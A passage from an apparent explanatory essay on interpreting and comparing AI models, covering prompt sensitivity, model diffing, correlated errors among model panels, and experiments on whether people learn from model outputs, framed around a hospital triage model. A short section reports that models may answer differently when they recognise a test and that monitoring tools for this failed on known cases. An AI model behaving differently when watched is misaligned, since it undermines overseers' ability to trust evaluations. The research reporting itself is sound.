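None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when the predictor could use the tools more often. The tools' output usually mentioned both the detail in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

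Similar tools have done better in some auditing games, where the faults are planted. A planted fault tends to leave something out of place in the model's activity, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural mistake is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out.

The tools were read-only, because letting the predictor change the prompt would have given away the answer. Anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result, so the failure matters mostly for questions that no edit can settle.

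A nurse who asks the model why it gave an answer, instead of questioning it at scale, may get a wrong explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own replies, and the predictions improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. By contrast, people in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew their own weights better than observers did. Training models to explain themselves in free text had mixed results. The explanations helped weak readers predict the models' behaviour, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

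### When the wording decides the answer

All of these methods assume that a model's answer doesn't depend too much on the wording of the question. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for the opposites of the same words while varying the instructions and the number of examples. Its accuracy was about four times as high with the best prompt as with the worst.

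Yang and colleagues looked inside the network and found components whose output amounts to a description of the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse". On average, 73% of the components active when the model was given instructions were also active when it was given examples. They were more active when the model answered correctly, and turning them up fixed some of the failures. The model could evidently already do the task, but some prompts failed to trigger that ability. A wrong answer to one wording of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

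A prompt's wording can also shape a result that looks like a discovery. The prompt behind GPTKB gives 50 to 100 as a possible number of facts for a very popular subject, and only 5 or 10 for an obscure one. In the first catalogue, 860,000 subjects have 10 statements and 66,000 have 50. These numbers probably reflect the prompt more than how much the model knows about each subject.

More queries won't fix this if they all use the same wording. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model calls a certain patient urgent. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the true rate across reasonable wordings, and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of a single yes/no answer around the rate for its wording. With $W$ wordings and $n$ repeats of each, the standard error of the average is

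$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Wn}}$$

Take $\sigma_w = 0.15$ and $\sigma_r = 0.5$, which are invented but not extreme, and a budget of 1,000 queries.

| How the 1,000 queries are spent | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 repeats | 15 percentage points |
| 20 wordings, 50 repeats each | 4 percentage points |
| 1,000 wordings, 1 repeat each | 2 percentage points |

Asking a question a million times with one wording would still leave an error of 15 points. Bias studies usually avoid part of this error because both sides of a counterfactual pair use the same wording, so much of its effect cancels out. But the difference between the two sides may also depend on the wording. Qin and colleagues found that trivial changes to the layout could reverse the effects of particular words, so it is worth repeating at least some of the pairs in other phrasings.

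A false detail in a question can also carry over into the model's answer. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise ordinary cases, and GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it 65% of the time. Adding a cautionary instruction cut this to under 8%. Anyone who questions a model about made-up patients should therefore check that it isn't basing its advice on an error in the description.

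### Would it give the same answer again?

Asking a model a question once doesn't show how stable its answer is. While building the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the same question about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 statements in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32, so two people who each asked once could form quite different impressions of how much the model knows. Even among the shorter replies, the average overlap between two lists was 0.67.

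One remedy is to repeat every question, but this takes a lot of computation with reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) do the repetition in advance, running a reasoning model ten times on each of many questions and recording how often it reaches the same answer. They also remove parts of the question one at a time to see how much each removal changes the answer. Then they train a copy of the model to predict these results from one written chain of reasoning.

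GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The trained forecasters were more accurate and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This suggests that the reasoning contains clues to the model's later behaviour that a reader misses. A hospital could use such a forecaster to send shaky answers to a doctor for review. But it wouldn't help anyone understand the model better, because it returns only a number without explaining it.

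### Questions that look like tests

A model may answer a question differently when it recognises the question as a test. The emergency cases would be easy to recognise as tests because they are short and tidy, and the same four multiple-choice questions follow each one. If a model answers such cases more carefully, the experiment could understate how much a patient's background affects its advice on a real ward. Comparing the two versions in a pair can't reveal this, because both look equally like a test.

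Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use tools that read the models' internal activity to look for unstated awareness of being tested. Nobody has an independent record of what the models recognised, so the results are hard to interpret, and the reports are mostly cautious about how far to trust the tools. Three such tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a bad sign for their use on this harder question.

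Ordinary querying can partly show whether a model answers differently when it recognizes a test. CHIVE works mainly from real conversations, which contain fewer of the usual signs of a test. A researcher can also vary those signs, for example by presenting the same patient once as a tidy case with four options and once as a nurse's hurried note. If the advice changes, the cause might be the format rather than recognition of a test. Another version could keep the hurried note and add a line saying that somebody will score the answer, which isolates that one clue but leaves subtler ones untested. A hospital that already uses the model can compare its test answers with the advice in its records of ordinary shifts, which is a better comparison because nobody was running an experiment then.

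## Comparing one model's answers with another's

When a hospital replaces its triage model, it has two models that can answer the same cases. Suppose the nurses have the complete table for each, and the tables differ on 2% of the rows, or about 21,000. In nearly all of those rows, the patient is over 65 and sweating but has no chest pain, and only the new model returns "urgent". It may have learned that older people can have a heart attack without chest pain. A nurse with only one table would have had no particular reason to pick out those rows from a million.

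A difference between two models' answers is only a lead to investigate, because equally accurate models can rely on different signs due to chance in training. Comparing models also can't reveal anything that both failed to learn.

### Finding the differences automatically

Language models have no complete table, and they answer in paragraphs instead of levels. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to compare two language models using only their replies.

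1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Show each pair of replies to another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and have it list the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder and group the descriptions that have similar meanings. With the names left in, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" might end up in different groups.
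4. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each group into a hypothesis that somebody could test, such as "gives shorter answers".
5. Assign the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions named, and drop the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

They then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, a judge model picked the one that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which it picked one, and the accuracy $a$ is the share of those picks that matched the hypothesis. Earlier work had used a single score that amounts to

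$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always comes from the predicted model scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every case but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time also scores 0.1. The first would be far more useful for learning how the models differ.

The rival method feeds both models' replies to a separate "reader" model. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to find features of the reader's internal activity that are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's. These features therefore belong to the reader, not to the models being compared.

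The two methods were about equally accurate, averaging above 87% on two models that researchers had trained to behave oddly. On two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method scored 63.4% and the feature method 72.3%. But the simple method's findings were easier to use. It found that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the feature method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting tables, which had risen from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%.

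Both methods missed a hidden behavior in one of the altered models, which researchers had trained to assume that the user was a woman. The model did this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave much opportunity for this, and the assumption was rare even on those prompts. Someone who compares two medical models on general conversation could miss a difference in the same way.

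Two models may give different probabilities to possible next words even when their replies look the same. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that these differences can reveal what a model's extra training was about, even when the models are compared on unrelated text. Kempf and colleagues also compared probabilities but mostly found differences in formatting.

### Why a hypothesis needs fresh prompts

A model asked to hypothesize how two sets of replies differ will nearly always find a difference. Suppose the replies come from two identical models, and the model writing the hypothesis can notice 100 unrelated features, each of which appears in half of all replies. With 20 replies from each model, about four of the features will, by chance, appear in at least seven more replies from one model than from the other, such as 14 against 7. The hypothesis will probably describe one of these features.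 Testing it on the same 40 replies would seem to confirm it, because it was based on them. In 40 new replies, a difference that large in the same direction would appear only about 2% of the time.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues build this precaution into their method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They group prompts by topic and split each group in two. GPT-5 reads replies to prompts from one half and writes a hypothesis. A cheaper model then reads single replies to prompts from the other half, without being told which model wrote them, and uses the hypothesis to score how likely each is to come from the original model. If the hypothesis is good, the original model's replies should get higher scores than the altered model's.

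Fresh prompts are not enough when there are many hypotheses. If 135 of them described differences between identical models, about seven would still pass a test with a 5% error rate. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each hypothesis has a p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real difference. The procedure puts the $M$ p-values in order from the smallest, finds the largest $i$ for which

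$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $i$ hypotheses. This aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. With 135 hypotheses, a lone finding would need a p-value below 0.0004.

Skipping this kind of check can let through many false findings. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, mostly one model at a time, and then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries. Without statistical testing, an estimated 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Keeping half of the queries for testing brought the share of false patterns close to the 10% target, but the methods then found 36% fewer real patterns on average. A nurse reading an untested list of differences between two models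 should probably expect many of them to be wrong.

### Side effects of changing a model

Pope and colleagues used their method to look for unintended effects of three changes to language models. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements of opinion or personality (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
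|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing the weights to change ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model kept to the question better, as its makers probably hoped. It also rejected harmful statements more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest it picked up these tendencies from DeepSeek's earlier training along with the reasoning, though the comparison can't confirm the cause.

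The edited facts had stranger effects. One edit made the model name Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where a certain man died. Afterwards, the model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also endorsed dominance and deception more often. A standard test that recorded only the model's "yes" or "no" answers to the opinion statements showed almost no change.

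Training a model to forget Harry Potter had milder effects. The model more often left sentences unfinished or gave people the wrong profession. GPT-5 also proposed 135 differences in the model's answers to the opinion statements, but the test confirmed none of them, which is reassuring about the method.

A hypothesis that passes can still be partly wrong, because it may combine several differences and the test shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the models apart.

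### Five models voting

If one model has learned things that another hasn't, several models together might work like a panel of experts. Averaging the judgments of Goldberg's 29 clinicians helped because much of their random error cancelled out.

Suppose five models each answer a yes/no question, such as whether a patient needs a doctor now, and each is right 80% of the time. The panel takes the majority answer. If the models make their mistakes independently, the panel is right whenever at least three of them are:

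$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

If they all make exactly the same mistakes, the vote is always unanimous and the panel is no better than one model.

| How the models make mistakes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Independently | 94% |
| All five share one answer on 40% of questions and answer independently on the rest | 89% |
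| Always together | 80% |
| Always in groups of exactly three | 67% |

The last row shows that a panel can do worse than its members. On average, one of the five models is wrong on each question, an error rate of one in five. If exactly three models were wrong whenever any were, the majority would be wrong on a third of the questions.

Running one model five times is not equivalent to asking a panel. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict how individual people would vote, and Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters.

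### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies also share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, which had 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

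We can convert this overlap into a number of independent voters. If the errors of $n$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand models are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

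*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. By the same measure, ten people were worth between four and six independent voters.

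Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But when Kohli looked only at sentences on which at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Three independent models with 92% accuracy would reach 98% by voting, but these three reached only 93.3%. Ten weaker models had a lower error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Mixing strong and weak models made a panel's errors more independent, but on this task the three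 strong models alone still voted more accurately than a mixed panel of eleven.

The overlap was even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that lawyers had checked. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

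Voting can work better when there are many possible wrong answers. If two of five models give the same correct number and the other three give three different wrong ones, the correct number still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can therefore succeed even when errors are substantially correlated. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that panels of different models shared few enough errors for voting to help. A hospital would have to measure how often the models make the same errors on its own cases, using ones whose answers it already knows.

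### What to do when models agree or disagree

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. But they were unanimously wrong about 29 times, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The old and new triage models might share even more mistakes if both learned from the same hospital's records.

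Disagreement between models is more useful for deciding which answers to check. In Kohli's experiment, the models disagreed on 68% of the items, and those items contained about 90% of the panel's errors. A person who checked only those items would have found most of the errors but would still have had to check most of the items.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software translation project whose developers had accepted faulty code. They discovered the fault only because they tried a second model to save money and its version behaved differently. Two different answers can both be acceptable, so a disagreement is a reason to check, not proof of an error.

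A second model can help check the first one's answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first one's words. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The models were small, and on some trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

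The nurse can also learn from a disagreement. She can take one of the sweating patients over 65, change one finding at a time in both models' inputs, and see which changes make the answers match. If adding chest pain makes them match, sweating affects the two models' answers differently when chest pain is absent. A cardiologist can explain whether sweating should matter in patients without chest pain, and the hospital can check what happened to such patients.

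## Experiments on whether people learn from a model's answers

A nurse who has traced a disagreement between two triage models may feel that she has learned something. A few experiments have tested whether such feelings are accurate by showing people a model's output and measuring what they could do afterwards.

### Mugshots and judges

Judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, this should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people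 arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Because the model predicts judges' decisions, these results are not evidence that a face shows who is dangerous.

The researchers wanted to know what the model had found in the faces. Age, sex, race, skin colour, impressions such as trustworthiness, and other people's guesses about who would be jailed together explained only 22% of the variation in its predictions. Studying real mugshots was unlikely to reveal the rest, because any two faces differ in too many ways. People saw pairs of real defendants matched for sex, race and age group, and guessed which one the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time, even with feedback after every guess.

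Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore made counterfactual pairs. They couldn't simply adjust the pixels to raise the prediction, because the result soon stops looking like a face. Instead they trained a second network, a generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic mugshot. If $m$ is the model that predicts jailing, they could then change the face in small steps of size $\eta$:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z))$$

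The gradient $\nabla_z$ gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. After hundreds of steps, the face is still recognisably similar, but the prediction has changed a great deal. In one example, it ranged from 13% to 41%, while judges jailed about 23% of defendants overall. Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's weights, but someone with black-box access could estimate it from many queries.

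The first test of the method used age, where the correct answer was known. Viewers who were told only that the two faces differed in some hidden way picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

They then showed 54 people 50 pairs of faces each and paid them for every correct guess about which face had the higher predicted chance of jailing. At first the viewers did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. When asked what they had noticed, nearly 40% mentioned grooming. The faces with lower predictions looked tidier and cleaner.

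The viewers might have imagined this, so the researchers asked 343 other people to rate 32,881 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The model's predictions were indeed lower for better-groomed defendants. The ratings were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.14 between different people's ratings of the same photograph, but averaging several ratings removes some of the noise.

To look for a second feature, the researchers had to stop grooming from changing along with the prediction. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score, and trained a new model on these pairs. Since grooming was equal in the two groups, it could not help the new model tell them apart. They also matched on skin tone. The alternative was to cancel any change in grooming at each step, but their program for estimating grooming in artificial faces was imperfect, and its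 errors would have built up over hundreds of steps. Another 52 people viewed faces altered with the new model, and about 22% of their comments described a wider, fuller or heavier face. Heavier faces had lower predicted rates of jailing.

### From the model to the judges

The viewers had learned something about the model, which predicts judges' decisions imperfectly. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore compared both features with judges' actual decisions about 9,604 defendants whose cases were not in the model's training data.

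| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Jailing rate of the top quarter, compared with the bottom quarter | 5.5 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Change in jailing rate for each extra point on the nine-point scale | −2.0 points | −2.3 points |
| The same, holding the other feature and all the known ones constant | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |

The result for heavy faces hardly changed when the researchers controlled for everything else they had measured. The result for grooming fell by half and was only borderline statistically significant, so it is the weaker finding, even though more viewers noticed it.

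Neither result shows that judges react to these features. A scruffy defendant might also be ill, poor or addicted to drugs, and the judge might be responding to that. The researchers had people rate the mugshots for signs of mental illness and poverty, and looked at who had been arrested for drugs. Both patterns remained after they accounted for these factors. They also ran an experiment in which online volunteers played the judge. They randomly assigned each artificial defendant a criminal record and randomly altered the face to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. The volunteers were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This is good evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, but the volunteers were not judges and their decisions did not send anyone to jail.

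Most of the variation in the model's predictions also remains unexplained. Adding the two new features to all the known ones raised the explained share from 22% to 27%. Some of the rest is probably error, and some may come from real features that another round would find. The results don't explain why a heavy face would help a defendant.

The most interesting result for anyone hoping to learn know-how from a model came from 15 people who worked in a public defender's office or a legal aid society. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked them what judges base these decisions on, they talked about criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, and the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. But when they looked at pairs of real mugshots and guessed whom the judge had jailed, they did about as well as the model. Their guesses accounted for 1.65% of the variation in judges'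 decisions and the model's predictions for 1.66%. (Both figures are low because judges' decisions are hard to predict from a face.)

Together, the practitioners and the model accounted for 3.38%, slightly more than the sum of their separate shares. Combining them would have added little if both had been using the same features. The practitioners seem to have had know-how that they couldn't put into words, and the model had learned something different. There were only 360 guesses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that a model's answers can add to an expert's skill even when they don't include what the expert knows.

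### Skin, eyes and X-rays

Altered images have also helped doctors find out what medical models rely on. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five programs, including two publicly available smartphone apps, that judge from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is dangerous. For each program, the researchers trained a generator to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the program considered harmless and one that it considered malignant. They designed the training so that the generator would change only details that affected the program's answer.

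Two dermatologists then reviewed thousands of these images without knowing which program was involved or which version it classified as malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma, a type of skin cancer, and described the differences in their own words.

Darker pigment in the mark was the most common difference for every program, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. Several programs used other medical signs, such as the number of colours or an irregular network of pigment. But the dermatologists noticed changes with no obvious connection to cancer, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole picture.

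DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of tint directly, because a computer can change a photograph's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran all five programs again. Making an image pinker made the program DeepDerm more likely to classify it as benign and the app Scanoma more likely to classify it as malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. Most of the other findings have no such check, because there is no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else.

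A doctor who knows this has a particular reason to doubt Scanoma if it labels a mole malignant in a photograph taken under pinkish light, and she could take another picture. A more worrying finding, and one that is harder to act on, is that darker skin around the mark pushed the programs towards "malignant". It was unclear from the images whether the programs were responding to the patient's skin tone or to poor lighting.

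In the dermatologists' pairs, several things could change at once. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google separated these changes in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024). They trained a generator whose settings each control a different aspect of the image, changed one setting at a time, and kept the settings that most often moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. Testing the settings separately makes it less likely that one striking change will hide the others. A panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each setting seemed to show.

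The study covered eight tasks using photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in Google's summary of the work, describe three kinds of result:

- **Known signs.** A model that detected cataracts relied on the spoke-like streaks that eye doctors look for.
- **Possible discoveries.** Paler eyelid edges went with higher predictions of long-term blood sugar. Earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, so this may be worth following up.
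- **Misleading signs.** Thicker eyeliner lowered a model's prediction of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women wear more eyeliner than men and tend to have less haemoglobin.

Like the barometer needle, the eyeliner predicts something it doesn't affect. Someone who didn't know how make-up and haemoglobin vary between the sexes could easily have taken it for a medical discovery, which is a good reason to have more than one kind of expert on the panel. A model that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays had a similar problem. It seemed to use the position of the collarbone, which also looks different when technicians take the X-ray from the front, as they do for patients in bed. The researchers checked the records and found that the share of X-rays taken this way differed by race.

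Neither study measured whether the doctors improved at anything. The experts supplied the descriptions, and the researchers treated these as results about the models. To test whether the descriptions are useful, someone would have to give them to other dermatologists and see whether this helps them catch more of the programs' mistakes. A later project, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), used a newer type of generator to produce altered retinal images and tested whether they looked real to ophthalmologists and AI researchers. This kind of work needs realistic images, but their realism doesn't show that anyone learns from them.

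### Tips for running a kitchen

Performance is easier to measure in a game. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), players managed a virtual kitchen and had to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. The chef was quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server was the opposite, and the sous-chef was average at everything. Players had to decide whether to give an idle worker an unsuitable job or keep that worker free for a better one. In some games, the chef left after two rounds.

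The researchers had a program that could play perfectly, but a complete record of its moves would have been as hard to learn from as the triage table. They wanted the single sentence that would help players most. To find it, they recorded 355 people playing without advice and used a quantity called $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the best total result still possible after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They scored each possible tip $\rho$ by

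$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\,a^{\rho}_{i,t}\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of recorded games, $T$ is the number of time steps, and $s_{i,t}$ is the situation in game $i$ at step $t$. The action $a^{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the one the tip recommends if the tip applies in that situation, and otherwise whatever the player did.

Suppose a player leaves the server idle, and the game will then take at least 38 steps in total, even with perfect play from there. If telling the server to cook would have made 35 steps possible, a tip that recommends cooking gains three steps at that point. A tip's score is the sum of these gains over all the recorded games, so the best tip corrects a mistake that players make often and that adds many steps. The method assumes that following the tip won't greatly change the situations players get into, which the researchers say was roughly true.

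New players then received this tip, one of two others, or none. The first of the other two came from a simpler program that favoured the perfect player's most frequent actions, whether or not they mattered much. The second was the tip that most earlier players had recommended after finishing.

| | Full staff | After the chef left |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the main experiment | 1,317 | 1,011 |
| Tip chosen with $Q^*$ | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
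| Tip based on frequent actions | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |
| Tip from earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Fewest steps possible | 20 | 34 |
| Average steps in the last round with the $Q^*$ tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Perfect in the last round with the $Q^*$ tip | 35% | 19% |
| Perfect in the last round in the other groups | 24% to 29% | Under 1% |

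In both versions of the game, players given the $Q^*$ tip did better than players given either alternative tip or no tip. After the chef left, players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that players with the $Q^*$ tip reached in their first. The tip from earlier players helped somewhat, but it was vague in one version and wrong in the other. Those players had chosen it from a list of 13 or 14 tips that included the $Q^*$ tip.

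The tip based on frequent actions is the clearest evidence that a correct statement about a perfect player can be useless to a learner. The tip was to have the sous-chef plate twice when the chef is missing. A perfect player does this, but players who received the tip did worse than those who received none. Plating comes late in the game, when a player who has mishandled the cooking can do little about it.

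There is also some evidence that players learned more from the $Q^*$ tip than the one instruction it contained. Those told that the server should cook twice also began to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, parts of the perfect strategy that nobody had mentioned to them. Players in the other groups mostly did not discover the rest of the strategy. Having the server cook frees the sous-chef for other work, which players could discover once they tried it.

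Not all players tried the tip immediately. The server is slow at cooking, and they had just spent two rounds learning to avoid giving it that job. In an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), one player reported ignoring the tip because it seemed wrong, having trouble, and then trying it: "I tried it and came out ahead". Another never worked out how to use it. The share of players who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds, but more people followed the earlier players' worse advice because it seemed more sensible.

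Bastani and colleagues then tested, with 1,496 players, whether it would help to get more people to follow the tip. They paid some to follow it in the first two rounds after the chef left, and told others that successful players had done so. Payment raised the proportion following the tip in the last round by 18 percentage points, but improved the average result by only 0.4 steps. Payment combined with the message about successful players raised the proportion by 13 points and made practically no difference to the result. Players also had to adjust the rest of their game, and paying them to follow the tip didn't teach them how to do that.

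These are large, well-controlled experiments, and the gains are clear. However, the kitchen was the same in every round after the chef left, and nothing in it was random, so players may have learned one solution rather than a skill that would work in another kitchen. The tip also stayed on the screen throughout, so players did not have to remember it. The results may not carry over to a hospital, which has more than three workers and no perfect strategy that a program can calculate.

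### Predicting what a model will do

Other researchers have asked people to predict a model's answers, which is the most direct test of whether they understand how it behaves. But people can score well on this test without having learned anything about the model. Suppose the triage model is right about 90% of patients and an experienced nurse knows the right answer for all of them. She can predict the model correctly 90% of the time by giving her own answer. If the researchers choose cases so that the model is wrong on half of them, the same strategy scores 50%, and she can only do better by knowing something about the model.

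Hase and Bansal took this precaution in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They compared five kinds of explanation for models that classified film reviews or rows of personal data. In one test, people studied some of the model's answers with explanations, then predicted its answers to new cases without explanations. In the other, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted the new answer after the researchers changed the case. Only two kinds of explanation clearly helped, each in just one of the tests. LIME, which fits a simple surrogate to the model's answers around one case, helped people predict new answers for the personal data. An explanation based on similar examples helped them predict the effects of changes. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped them, so a hospital shouldn't choose an explanation tool based on which one its nurses prefer.

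One experiment is more encouraging for questioning. In *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues had people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, and when it would fail. The explanations they tested, such as maps of the parts of the picture the model relied on, made no difference, but people did improve when they saw the model's answer right after guessing it. Like the mugshot viewers, they learned from the model's answers without seeing how it worked.

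*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared altered images with heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. The model was used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the participants were not medical experts. Those who saw altered X-rays understood the model better than those who saw either of two types of heat map. This makes sense because a heat map can show that the lower left lung mattered, but not whether it would have to be cloudier or clearer to change the answer.

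A person who can predict a model's estimates may still miss its mistakes. In a series of experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw the simple formula behind it, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at following them when they were right. People who saw either formula were worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the apartments' unusual details.

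*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone, but that adding explanations did not increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

### What the experiments tested

Understanding should let a nurse predict new cases, act well without the model and tell when its advice will fail. None of these experiments tested all three.

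| Experiment | Predicting new cases | Acting without the model | Telling when it will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 67% correct on new altered pairs | Not tested | Not tested |
| Skin images | Dermatologists described the models but did not have to predict them | Not tested | Suggested causes of failure, but not whether doctors would catch them |
| Virtual kitchen | Not tested in a new kitchen | Better play, with one tip on the screen | Not tested |
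| Film reviews and personal data | Few explanations helped | Not tested | Not tested |
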